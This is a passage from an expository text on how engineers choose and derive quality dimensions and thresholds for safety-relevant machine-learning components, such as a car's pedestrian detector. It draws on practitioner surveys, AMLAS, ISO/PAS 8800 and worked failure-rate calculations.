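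## Choosing dimensions project by project

A team with a new pedestrian detector has no accidents to learn from when it decides which qualities to test, so it may overlook some. Surveys suggest that practitioners largely agree that accuracy and reliability are important, but agree much less about other qualities.

### What practitioners test now

Lewis and colleagues surveyed 22 practitioners from a government technology centre, a research institute and a large company in August and September 2025 to check their own model of component qualities. When asked which properties they usually test, or should test, in machine-learning models, the practitioners gave 128 answers, which the researchers sorted into 44 groups. Accuracy accounted for about 19% of the answers, and inference quality, latency (the delay before a model responds) and bias for about 6% each. Practitioners mentioned most of the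 other groups only once or twice.

The researchers concluded that testing today concentrates on the quality of predictions. The figures only partly support this. About 24 of the 128 answers (19%) named prediction quality, or roughly one per participant, and four in five named something else. But the question mixed what people test with what they think they should test, so actual practice may be narrower than the answers indicate.

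Participants also rated the 30 attributes in the model for importance and for difficulty of testing:

| Rating | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Most important | Reliability, testability, deployability, functional correctness, robustness |
| Least important | Domain adaptability, portability, replaceability, reusability, explainability |
| Hardest to test | Resistance to malicious use, resilience, societal and ethical risk, interpretability, explainability |
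| Easiest to test | Use of computing resources, retrainability, monitorability, reproducibility, response time |

Explainability is among the least important qualities and among the hardest to test, although EASA calls it a key property of any safety-related AI system.

Participants gave mixed ratings to health and safety, which belongs to the "Responsible AI" category along with fairness. More participants rated this category as not important to test than any other. Lewis and colleagues suggest that testing these qualities may not seem worth the effort, or that people assume somebody else handles them, for example while collecting data. A simpler explanation is that many participants may build software that can't injure anyone. The published breakdown of participants covers their roles and experience but not whether their software could cause injury.

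The survey was also limited to people the researchers invited. The participants came from only three kinds of organisation, and more than half had done no more than read about quality attributes. The results provide little evidence of what carmakers do.

Habibullah (2025), in *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems*, comes closer to the car industry. A non-functional requirement states how well software must work, rather than what it must do. Habibullah interviewed ten practitioners and researchers, then analysed 30 survey responses collected from September 2021 to April 2022. Respondents from universities rated accuracy, completeness, integrity and reliability highest, while those from industry chose reliability, accuracy, integrity and justifiability.

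Interviewees disagreed more about other qualities. Some considered portability unimportant because teams often build a model for particular hardware, while others considered it important because teams reuse models elsewhere. Each group can be right about the projects it had in mind.

Most survey respondents (72%) defined such requirements for the whole system, while 17% defined them for the model and 11% for the data. This fits the argument that safety is a property of the whole system, but system-level requirements give the developer of a detector little to test. Nearly all respondents (93%) agreed that how to measure a requirement depends on context. Interviewees found explainability, fairness and robustness hard to measure, and many struggled to say how their teams recorded measurements.

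### How Siebert and colleagues build a list for one project

Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues (2021), in *Construction of a quality model for machine learning systems*, start from the view that the important qualities depend mainly on the use. They therefore don't attempt a complete list. Their method has six steps, which a team repeats as the project changes. In practice it comes down to this:

1. Describe the use case. Fujitsu's accounting centre receives purchase order requests, which staff used to sort into three categories. A learned classifier now sorts them, a monitor looks for wrong classifications, and rules written by experts correct them. Fujitsu wanted to save time and money while staying about as accurate as its staff.
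2. List the entities, meaning the things whose quality matters. They fall under five views: the model, the data, the surrounding system, the infrastructure (such as hardware and training software) and the environment, which includes users and society. To avoid overlooking any, the team goes through the project phase by phase, from understanding the business problem to running the finished product.
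3. Assign properties to each entity, such as stability to the trained model.
4. Choose a metric for each property.
5. Set a threshold that says which values are acceptable.

The Fujitsu case produced a table of 28 properties: nine for the model, nine for the data, four across two kinds of monitor, three for the infrastructure and three for the environment. The researchers refer to the conventional ISO/IEC standard for the ordinary software around the model.

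Two invented classifiers illustrate the last step. Both are decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. The F-score combines precision and recall into one number.

| Property | Metric | Target | Classifier C1 | Classifier C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | F-score | At least 95% | 95% | 97% |
| Interpretability | Questions in the tree | At most 20 | 20 | 300 |
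| Interpretability | Depth of the tree | At most 5 | 3 | 10 |

C2 is more accurate, but only C1 meets every target. Without interpretability, the team would have chosen C2, so the choice of dimensions decides which product Fujitsu gets. Choosing C1 is reasonable for purchase orders, because people at Fujitsu had trouble finding the cause of wrong classifications and a wrongly sorted order can be sorted again. For a pedestrian detector, two points of accuracy would be far too much to give up for a readable tree.

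Siebert and colleagues also describe how a team can weight the results and combine them into a single index, as is common for ordinary software. This is dangerous for safety-relevant software. If the detector's team weights ten properties equally, a detector that misses every pedestrian but is perfect on the other nine properties scores 90%. Requiring the detector to meet a separate threshold for each property avoids this.

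Fujitsu Laboratories tested the result in three small studies. In the first, six people, including developers and a project manager, reviewed 22 properties and said they already knew and used 77% of them. In the second, they reviewed 34 measures. They already used 45%, wanted to use another 28%, didn't use 15% because of cost or technical difficulty, and considered 10% unnecessary. In the third, six developers reviewed six measures and judged 83% of them effective.

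The 28% is probably the best sign that the method is useful, because it consists of measures the teams wanted but lacked. The 77% shows that the list made sense to developers, but also that most of it was not new to them. Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the method lacks a comprehensive evaluation, and purchase orders are very different from safety-relevant functions such as braking.

### Two other ways to choose

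*A Framework for Managing Quality Requirements for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2024) describes a process for doing this, with car perception as the example. A team selects and ranks the types of quality that matter, defines each one for its own system and decides which parts of the system it applies to. Reliability, for instance, can mean that the code runs without crashing or that the training data contain little noise. The team then looks for conflicts between qualities, compiles a catalogue of measurements, and fills in a form for each requirement with a reason, a metric, a target, any conflicting requirements and the person responsible.

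The researchers compare their framework with Siebert and colleagues' method, which they find lacks ranking, a catalogue of definitions and guidance on trade-offs. This is somewhat harsh, since Siebert's 2021 paper defines every property in its table and mentions weights for trade-offs, though it doesn't work through an example. The framework's main practical addition is the form, especially the fields for a reason and a responsible person.

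However, filling in the form does not ensure that a threshold is sensible. In the worked example, a lane-detection model must reach an F-score of 99.99999%, which allows about one mistake for every 5 million correct detections. By the test-size rule, a team would need roughly 15 million independent examples without a mistake to support that claim at 95% confidence. The reason given on the form explains why accuracy matters in a car, but not why the target is this high.

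Five practitioners, three of them from the car industry, discussed the framework in four interviews in 2023. All saw a need for it. Two thought it would help most with a new system or a large overhaul, and three said that filling in the form for every requirement would take too long. All five were responding to a presentation of the framework, and none had used it on a project.

In *A Software Quality Model for ML Systems*, Booking.com instead chose a set of characteristics that it considers fundamental to any of its machine-learning systems. It then divided them into sub-characteristics concrete enough for particular development practices to affect, so a team with a poor score knows what to do next. But a safety team also has to list qualities that no known practice improves, because those may be the reason not to use a learned component at all.

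### When qualities conflict

Choosing dimensions also means deciding what to do when they conflict. Habibullah reports that the people interviewed for *Automotive Perception Software Development* described conflicts between safety and cost, accuracy and usability, and cost and comfort. Habibullah and colleagues add examples from perception:

- Accuracy and interpretability: deep neural networks recognise images accurately but give little insight into how they do it.
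- Accuracy and privacy: blurring faces and licence plates in the images protects passers-by but may make detection less accurate.
- Safety and speed: combining the answers of several models may be safer, but the car has to wait for all of them.

A 2025 literature review by Vladislav Indykov and colleagues collects potential trade-offs of this kind and design tactics for achieving each quality. Lewis and colleagues compared the review with their own model and concluded that it would not have changed their list.

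The braking system has a conflict of its own. The detector reports a pedestrian when its score passes a cut-off, and lowering the cut-off finds more people but raises more false alarms. Suppose the carmaker allows one missed encounter in 1,000 and one needless emergency stop per 100,000 km:

| Cut-off | Missed encounters | Needless emergency stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 in 1,000 | 1 per 200,000 km |
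| 0.3 | 0.8 in 1,000 | 1 per 60,000 km |

Each setting meets one limit and breaks the other. A cut-off in between may meet both. If none does, the developers need a better model, or the vehicle's engineers must decide whether one of the limits can change. Without the second dimension, the developers would have chosen 0.3 and missed this conflict.

### Applying the method to the pedestrian detector

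The carmaker's team could begin with this description of how the system will be used. The car brakes for pedestrians at speeds up to 50 km/h, by day and night, when visibility is at least 60 metres. The driver remains in charge. The detector does not learn on the road, and it gives the braking code a yes or no. Annotators label the recordings with the correct answers.

The team then lists the entities and fills in the rest. All of the thresholds are invented.

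| Entity | Property | Metric | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Finds pedestrians | Share of encounters missed | 1 in 1,000 for each group: adults on foot, children, wheelchair users, people pushing bicycles |
| Model | Raises few false alarms | Needless emergency stops | 1 per 100,000 km |
| Model | Robust to darkness, rain and fog | Share of encounters missed in each condition | 1 in 1,000 |
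| Model | Does not rely on misleading cues | Share of encounters missed away from zebra crossings | 1 in 1,000; no metric yet for other cues |
| Training data | Completeness | Combinations of conditions without images | None without a written reason |
| Test data | Label accuracy | Disagreements between two teams of annotators | All settled before the test |
| Test data | Independence | Streets that also appear in the training data | None |
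| Infrastructure | Speed | Time from image to answer on the car's chip | 0.15 seconds |
| Infrastructure | Faithful conversion | Encounters missed by the version on the chip | Same limits as for the model |
| System | Recognises poor visibility | Share of time below 60 metres in which the car warns the driver | 99% |
| Environment | Pedestrians resemble those in the test | Yearly comparison of the mix of groups on customers' roads | New test if any group's share doubles |
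| Records | Traceability | Releases whose model, data and tests the team can trace to a hazard | All |

The last row covers traceability, which the Fujitsu table does not include. The team would not have thought of it by going through the five views either, because records do not clearly belong under model, data, system, infrastructure or environment. In their 2020 paper, Siebert and colleagues asked whether the views should also cover documents such as requirements and experiment reports, but left the question open. For safety-relevant software, the views should cover these documents.

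The team also has to say what it left out:

| Dimension | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | It can be high even if the detector never reports anyone |
| Interpretability | A model simple enough for people to read would probably miss too many pedestrians |
| Equal numbers of images with and without pedestrians | Equal totals don't ensure that the data include every kind of pedestrian |
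| Age of the data | Old images can still be useful, and the yearly comparison catches changes on the road |
| Adaptability | The detector does not learn on the road |
| Calibration of scores | The braking code receives only a yes or no |
| Portability | All the cars use the same chip |
| Energy used in training | It does not affect whether the car hits anyone |
| Resistance to doctored images | The team considers attacks on emergency braking unlikely and found no agreed test |

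Several of these reasons depend on the design of the car. If the carmaker later makes the car slow down when the detector is unsure, calibration has to move to the first table. If next year's car has a new chip, portability has to move there too. The main benefit of recording the reasons for rejections is probably that the team can tell when to reopen a decision.

A long list also requires more testing. The four groups in the first row do not overlap, so a test that allows no misses needs 4 × 2,995 = 11,980 encounters. A detector that misses 1 person in 10,000, ten times better than required, has only about a 30% chance of passing the test in all four groups. The team can plan larger tests that allow a few misses, but every added group or condition requires more recordings. Showing that the detector meets the limit on needless stops would take about 300,000 km of driving without one.

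The method does not specify the thresholds. The limit of 1 in 1,000 came from engineers who had analysed the hazard. The 0.15-second limit has a similar origin, since a car travelling at 50 km/h has to start braking within 0.18 seconds to stop for a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead. A team that looked only at its chip might have set the threshold at the detector's 0.3 seconds, and its car would have passed the test but hit the pedestrian. The 99% for poor visibility and the doubling of a group's share are guesses, and an assessor should treat them as such.

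### Objections to choosing by project

One objection is that two competent teams could produce different lists of qualities for the same car. The surveys suggest this could happen, since practitioners disagree about portability and much else. Even the four people who sorted qualities for Lewis and colleagues agreed only moderately at first.

Some of this disagreement is about names. In *Documentation of Non-Functional Requirements for Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Bajraktari, Krause and Kücherer collected 58 requirements from the literature and merged them into 33 because many were synonyms or described similar things. For example, some researchers use "robustness" for what others call fault tolerance.

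A team that adapts an existing table will also tend to keep what is in it and overlook what isn't, as the missing row for traceability shows. Differences in use explain why Fujitsu's list differs from the carmaker's, but they would not explain differences between two lists for the same car. A carmaker could ask two groups to fill in the tables separately and then compare them, as it would have two teams label its test data. Any difference beyond naming would mean that one group had overlooked a quality or had a reason that the other should hear. None of these studies tried this, so it is unclear how much two such lists would differ.

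A more serious worry is that teams choose qualities they can easily measure. Lewis and colleagues found that participants tended to rate the least important attributes as relatively hard to test. People may be playing down qualities they find hard to test, or they may have little practice with qualities they consider unimportant. Robustness doesn't fit this pattern, because Lewis's participants rated it among the most important attributes, while Habibullah's interviewees found it hard to measure.

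Some qualities have also been studied far more than others. Habibullah and colleagues searched the Scopus database up to September 2021 and found 92,669 results on accuracy in machine learning. They found 214 on traceability, of which they estimated about 21 were relevant, and none on retrainability, which practitioners had named as important. The accuracy figure is inflated because almost every paper in the field reports some kind of accuracy, but a team looking for a ready-made metric will still find far more for accuracy than for traceability.

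The invented team may have made this mistake when it left out resistance to doctored images. Attacks may well be unlikely, but practitioners also rated this attribute the hardest to test, so an assessor should ask which of these led the team to leave it out. Listing properties before looking for metrics offers some protection, because a property without a metric stays visible as a gap, like the other misleading cues in the table. Shared tests would also help. Lewis and colleagues have built their model into an open-source tool, MLTE, whose catalogue has at least one example test for each attribute.

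Outside assessors have a different complaint, that reports from separate projects are hard to compare. If one carmaker limits missed encounters and another limits missed frames, the two reports don't show whose detector is better, and the two measures can rank detectors in opposite orders. This matters less to an authority that approves one car at a time, because it has to decide only whether that car is safe enough, and it can judge the project's list of qualities by the reasons given for it. A hospital choosing between two sepsis models has to compare them, and separate lists make that very difficult. A standard form, such as the one Habibullah and colleagues propose, makes reports easier to read side by side, but the numbers are comparable only if the projects also share a metric and test conditions.

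### Whether quality models find faults earlier

The strongest practical argument for writing such a list would be that it reveals problems before the product is in use. Lewis and colleagues asked survey participants whether they agreed that considering quality attributes in testing leads to finding more problems, and more varied ones, earlier. Fifteen strongly agreed and seven agreed. This is weak evidence, because the researchers asked for opinions on a positively worded statement and did not count problems.

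Bajraktari and colleagues went a little further by designing a template for documenting requirements and trying it in two IT companies. They report that requirements became more complete, which should help a team notice a missing group of pedestrians before it collects data. However, they did not report that either company found faults sooner. Similarly, Fujitsu's developers judged how effective measures were but did not record what the measures caught.

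A direct test would follow similar projects with and without a written quality model and count the faults found in each before and after release. Lewis and colleagues plan a larger evaluation of their model and a study of people using it in their tool.

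## Deriving the dimensions from hazards

The carmaker's team found its dimensions by going through the model, the data and the rest of the project, but safety engineers usually start from the harm. They list the ways the car could hurt somebody, work out how the detector could contribute, and look for the qualities that affect that contribution. A dimension then matters if failing on it could make a hazard more likely or undermine the evidence that the hazard is under control.

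The two halves of this rule pick out different dimensions:

| Dimension | Could failing on it make a hazard more likely? | Could failing on it undermine the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters missed | Yes, the car hits somebody | – |
| False alarms | Yes, the car behind runs into the braking car | – |
| Speed of the answer | Yes, the car brakes too late | – |
| Label accuracy of the test data | No | Yes, the test may not count some misses |
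| Traceability | Rarely | Yes, nobody can show which model the test covered |
| Interpretability | No | Only if the team relies on explanations as evidence |
| Energy used in training | No | No |

The rule would change at least one of the team's earlier decisions. The team left out resistance to doctored images partly because it found no agreed test for it. But a sticker that hides a pedestrian from the detector makes a collision more likely whether or not a test exists, so only the rarity of such attacks could justify leaving this quality out.

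The word "could" is broad. For example, poor portability might delay a repair, and the delay might lead to somebody being hurt. The rule is useful only if the team writes down how a shortfall in the quality could lead to harm and judges how likely that is.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins and colleagues apply a strict version of the rule in AMLAS, the University of York's method for building a safety argument about a learned component. It has six stages, which for the pedestrian detector go roughly as follows:

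1. Scoping. The team starts from the safety requirements on the whole car and works out which of them the detector must help to meet. The result mentions no model or metric. In the York example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position. Other sensors and the driver count at this stage, because they can reduce what the component has to do.
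2. Safety requirements. The team translates the result into terms that it can test on a model. A performance requirement might be to find any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. A robustness requirement might be to do so in all the expected lighting, whatever the person's pose. Experts or simulations then check that a component meeting these requirements would make the car behave safely.
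3. Data management. The team derives requirements for the data and collects data that meet them.
4. Model learning. Developers train several candidate models, test them on data kept back for the purpose, choose one, and log the reasons for their decisions.
5. Verification. People independent of the developers check every safety requirement at least once, by tests or by proofs. A proof counts only if it means something on the road, such as in rain, and not just for small changes to pixels.
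6. Deployment. Engineers put the model into the car, test it in realistic scenarios and monitor the assumptions behind it, such as daylight. They also predict its errors and design the car to tolerate them. Since people do not vanish, the car can ignore a gap of a few frames in the detection of somebody it has already found.

Only the second stage produces dimensions of the component, and Hawkins and colleagues always require two of them, performance and robustness. Security, usability or interpretability becomes a safety requirement only if the team can link it clearly to a safety outcome. Performance requirements also have to reflect how much harm an error could cause. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is much more dangerous than misreading it as 30 mph, though each counts as one error.

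Verification provides the direct evidence that the model meets its safety requirements. The quality of the data and the training process only supports that claim, so both correspond to the second half of the rule.

The stages also form a loop. If the detector fails in low sun during verification, the team may have to collect more data or reconsider the requirement. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) keeps this loop in a version of AMLAS for components that learn by trial and error.

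### What a safety argument contains

The six stages together produce a safety argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure. A claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence establishes facts, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

For the detector, the claim might be that it misses at most 1 encounter in 1,000 within the car's operating conditions. The evidence is a test of 2,995 encounters without a miss. The argument is the calculation behind that number and the reasons to think the recordings resemble real driving. A critic could object that the labels are wrong, that the recordings come from too few trips, or that the car contains a different version of the model. These objections lead to label accuracy, independence and traceability respectively, so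 writing the argument is a practical way to find the dimensions in the table's last column.

### How teams derive requirements under ISO/PAS 8800

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, works through the derivation that ISO recommends in PAS 8800 for a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A learned component decides whether the car is on a motorway. If it mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway, the car may offer hands-off driving there, and the driver may accept. The car could then leave its lane and hit something.

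ISO 26262 rates a hazard by how severe the injuries would be, how often the situation arises and how hard it is for people to control. The engineers rated this hazard 2 on each scale, which puts it below level A, so no special safety work is necessary under that standard. ISO 21448, which covers hazards without a malfunction, still calls for an assessment because severity and controllability are both above zero. A team that took its hazards only from ISO 26262 would have found no safety dimensions for this component.

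From there the engineers derive requirements in steps:

1. They start from a requirement on the whole system, to use diverse sensing to make sure that the car is where the feature is allowed.
2. They apply three properties from ISO's list. For robustness, a position error of 5 metres, moderate camera noise, or light to moderate rain or fog may reduce accuracy by less than 1%. For reliability, at least 99% of answers must be right, with no more than one false answer in ten hours. For fairness, accuracy may differ by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas or between wet and dry roads.
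3. They analyse what happens when the component is wrong. This adds a confidence score, which the component computes at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds.
4. They consider known weaknesses, such as sensors that drift out of adjustment, and require a check every ten minutes.
5. They add measures in the car and outside it, such as combining three kinds of sensor and updating the map daily.
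6. They gather the results into a list of nine requirements.

The list can be clearly traced back to a hazard, but its numbers cannot. A component that answers five times a second gives 180,000 answers in ten hours. If 1% may be wrong, it may make 1,800 errors, but the same requirement permits only one. The engineers offer the example as a proof of concept and describe a further step that should expose such problems. In that step, the team measures each metric in tests, estimates the resulting risk, and compares it with a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, the team tightens the requirements, for instance by raising the confidence limit from 0.80 to 0.85.

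At 100 km/h, one false answer in ten hours is one per 1,000 km. Meeting the target would then require that no more than 1 in 1,000 false answers lead to an undesired event, and somebody would have to show that drivers and the rest of the car prevent the others from doing so.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies PAS 8800 together with ISO 26262 to a simpler component, which estimates how much charge a battery has left. Even for this component, requirements have to pass in both directions between the AI system and the system around it.

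### How close the component is to the hazard

Before deriving anything, a team can ask whether a hazard can reach people through the component at all. In TR 5469, ISO/IEC sorts uses of AI into levels that answer this question. The examples here are invented:

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the running safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | The detector that triggers the brakes |
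| A2 | In the running system, but unable to make such decisions | A learned program that checks the camera for dirt |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development, with the same split over automatic decisions | A learned tool that helps to write or test the braking code |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A learned cruise control that sets the car's speed past parked vans |
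| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it cannot affect it | Voice control for the radio |

ISO/IEC combines these levels with three classes of technology, based on how far existing safety standards or additional methods can deal with the technology. The levels fit the two halves of the rule fairly well. At A1, the component's errors lead directly to the hazard, so performance and robustness matter most. At B, a poor tool can put faults into the product or hide faults that a test should have found. At D, the rule gives no dimensions for the component, but the team needs evidence that the separation works. Level C is the easiest to overlook. The cruise control never brakes for a pedestrian, but it affects how often such braking is needed.

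### From a tolerated failure rate to a miss rate

Hawkins and colleagues treat targets for the whole system as an input and do not show how to derive a figure like 0.93 from a tolerated number of accidents. For the pedestrian detector, this calculation is short.

Suppose the carmaker tolerates one failure to brake for a pedestrian per 10 million hours of driving, and the automatic system has to brake only once per 10,000 hours because drivers usually brake first. A driver who is on the road 400 hours a year and needs to brake for a pedestrian five times a year faces that situation once every 80 hours, and might leave 1 in 125 of those cases to the car.

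In 10 million hours the car then has to brake by itself 1,000 times and may fail once. If no other part can detect pedestrians, the detector may miss 1 encounter in 1,000. With a second sensor, the general form is

h = d × m × s,

where h is the tolerated number of failures per hour (1 in 10 million), d is how often the car has to brake by itself (1 in 10,000 hours), m is the share of encounters that the detector misses, and s is the share of those misses that the second sensor misses too. Without a second sensor, s is 1.

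| Second sensor | s | Permitted misses by the detector | Test without a miss, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 encounters |
| Lidar that catches 9 in 10 of the detector's misses | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 299 encounters |
| Lidar that catches only half, because fog affects both | 0.5 | 1 in 500 | 1,497 encounters |

The lidar cuts the carmaker's testing by nine-tenths only if the carmaker has other grounds for believing that the two sensors fail independently, and fog is a reason to doubt that they do. Otherwise, the carmaker has to show by testing that the lidar catches 9 in 10 of the detector's misses. By the usual test-size formula, that takes 29 misses, all caught. If the detector misses 1 encounter in 200, collecting 29 misses takes about 5,800 encounters, more than the test the lidar was supposed to shorten.

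The other inputs affect the detector's limit just as much. If the learned cruise control drives faster past parked vans and doubles how often emergency braking is necessary, the limit tightens from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If drivers come to trust the system and leave five times as many encounters to it, the limit becomes 1 in 5,000. These encounters are probably also harder than average, since a pedestrian whom the driver overlooked in the dark may be difficult for a camera too. A test on ordinary encounters would then overstate how well the detector works when the car needs it.

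Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking the tolerated rate from the performance of an existing system, from established standards or from the views of experts and other people affected. Engineering alone cannot determine it. Making the rate ten times stricter also makes the resulting limit ten times stricter.

The calculation also counts all pedestrians together, which can hide a very high miss rate for one group, such as the wheelchair users in the invented test. The team therefore has to state the hazard separately for each group before calculating.

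### Derivations in recent work

Pai (2025) does a similar calculation for aircraft in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. While the aircraft taxis, a learned detector finds No Entry signs in camera images and helps to warn the crew. The pilots remain the main protection, so a failure of the warning counts as "minor", for which aviation guidance allows a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Engineers divide this allowance among the parts with a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts combine into a failure of the whole. The sign detector's share is 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations.

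The system takes 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign and confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least 6. It therefore fails if the detector misses 7 or more. If each image has the same probability p of a miss, independently of the others, the probability of failure is the sum over i from 7 to 12 of

C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i),

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. At p = 0.124 this reaches the limit. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about 5 failures in 100,000, a quarter of what the system may have. A detector that misses one image in ten can therefore be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

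Pai also calculates how many images a test needs. The team needs at least 26,393 independent samples to estimate the miss rate to within 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error.

Pai concedes that consecutive images of one sign are not independent. He defends assuming independence because the assumption is used only to set the requirements, and verification must use realistic, dependent data. This defence works only if the team tests whole approaches as well as single images. Suppose glare hides one sign in ten in all 12 images and the detector makes no other errors. The detector then misses 10% of images, as the requirement allows, but the system fails to confirm one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Showing directly that the system meets its limit would take about 15,000 approaches without a failure.

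The result also depends on modelling choices. An earlier study of the same braking system allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image and required 5 detections out of 12. By Pai's formula, the system would fail about 4 times in 10,000 with those settings, twice his limit. Pai's requirements leave out false alarms and wrong classifications, which he says makes them too optimistic.

BMW used redundancy to make such numbers reachable. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the method behind the company's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, a camera, a lidar and a radar watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. After allowing for the uncertainty in such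 small counts, the researchers estimate that the combination fails about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as much data.

The saving again depends on independence, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis. If heavy spray blinds two of the sensors in 1 encounter in 10,000, the system fails about ten times as often as estimated. A test of 1,000 encounters has less than a 10% chance of including any such case.

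Neither calculation deals fully with robustness. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) argues against AMLAS's practice of treating robustness separately from performance. It proposes writing each requirement as a performance demand plus the conditions in which it must hold. For example, the detector must find pedestrians near the crossing from 50 metres away when the lens is slightly scratched. Pai reaches a related view by a different argument, and proposes that failures on abnormal inputs should count towards the same error allowance as other failures.

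To find the conditions, Shahbeigi and colleagues list 22 things that can degrade a camera image, in five groups, and combine the possible states within each group. After they remove combinations that make no sense, the groups have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations, or 252 in total. Demonstrating a limit of 1 in 1,000 in each situation would take about 755,000 encounters. Combining the groups with one another would give about 80 million situations. They leave choosing the most critical situations to future work, and a hazard analysis seems the natural way to choose them.

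They also exclude faults that only slow the camera or drop images, because these do not change what a picture shows. The hazard rule would include those faults, because a camera-based detector that receives no images cannot detect anyone.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

A team can derive dimensions only from hazards it knows about. The hazards that Uber's designers had in mind before the crash in Tempe would hardly have led them to require that the system keep an object's past positions when its label changes.

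Unknown causes of a known harm are a different problem from unknown kinds of harm. Everybody at Uber knew that hitting a pedestrian was a hazard. Testing against a limit on failures to brake for pedestrians would have revealed the fault, even if nobody understood its cause, provided that the tests included people crossing away from a crosswalk. To catch faults with unknown causes, the team therefore needs test data that resemble real driving more than it needs extra dimensions. Unknown kinds of harm are worse, because the team doesn't know what to measure. If nobody had realised that needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, the team would have had no reason to count false alarms, and good data would not have helped.

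Engineers have partial remedies for overlooked hazards. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to analyze the model's outputs in detail and report any new failure mode to the people who assess the whole system. A published list of qualities can also help. The Qualcomm engineers went through robustness, reliability and fairness one by one, which is a reasonable way to notice hazards as long as the team then asks how a lack of each property could lead to harm.

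These remedies suit narrow components best. A pedestrian detector has few ways to fail beyond missing a pedestrian, reporting one who isn't there, or responding too late. Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases depend on known failure modes and a stable design, whereas developers discover many abilities of generative AI systems only after training, and a supplier may update the model outside the system owner's control. A list of hazards for such a system is therefore likely to be incomplete from the start.

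### When nobody has divided up the car's target

The calculation for the detector began with a tolerated rate for the whole car and ended with a limit for one part. Werling and colleagues object that PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken the car's target down into error rates for the AI component, following ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. They say this has not happened for cars that drive without constant supervision. ISO 21448 suggests such a breakdown but is vague about how to do it.

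The problem is smaller when the driver is attentive, because simple code can limit how hard the car steers and the driver can handle the remaining errors. One lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours might then be tolerable, and a carmaker can demonstrate that rate on the road. Automatic emergency braking falls partly in this group, though its low demand rate depends on the driver staying attentive.

A team can choose dimensions even when a number is missing, because it only needs to know that a miss or a late answer can lead to a collision. Without the number, it cannot set thresholds or decide whether a more accurate detector is worth more than a faster one. It can use a provisional figure, provided that it records the assumption and revisits it later. BMW's team combined measured error rates with simulations of hazardous situations to estimate the risk of the whole car and see which uncertainties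 affected it most. That takes a lot of data about the car and the traffic, which a supplier that sells only a detector will rarely have.

### Favourable evidence

The people who write a safety argument usually want the product to go on sale. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, note that teams sometimes write the argument to document decisions they have already made. This can easily go wrong. Suppose a carmaker's detector misses 1 encounter in 200, which fails the limit of 1 in 1,000. If the carmaker then adds the claim that the lidar catches 9 in 10 of the misses, the limit becomes 1 in 100 and the detector passes, although nothing in the car has changed.

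One reply is to settle the hazards, limits and assumptions before anyone sees the test results. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), PAS 8800 presents the safety argument as an activity that continues throughout the system's life cycle, so outsiders at least have earlier versions to compare. The independent verification that AMLAS requires also helps.

Another reply comes from Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that Chen and colleagues build on. It requires teams to write down counterarguments, called defeaters, next to their claims, and to refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Evidence that supports a claim is therefore not enough if it leaves a defeater unresolved.

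It does not remove the incentive, since a team can write weak defeaters and refute them easily. Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the problems still unsolved in Assurance 2.0. An outside assessor who adds her own defeaters would be a better safeguard. She might write that the lidar fails in the same fog as the camera. The carmaker would then have to show how the lidar performed in foggy encounters that the detector missed, or take the lidar out of the argument and return to the figure of 1 in 1,000.

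## Whether one list could serve every component

A carmaker could not leave out an awkward dimension if somebody else had written the list. This gives a single standard list an obvious appeal. Assessors would apply it to every AI component, from the pedestrian detector to a hospital's sepsis model. The argument for it rests on three premises:

1. Assessors need results that they can compare.
2. Buyers and suppliers need common terms.
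3. If nobody lists a dimension, nobody checks it.

All three are broadly true, but they support something weaker than one list for everything.

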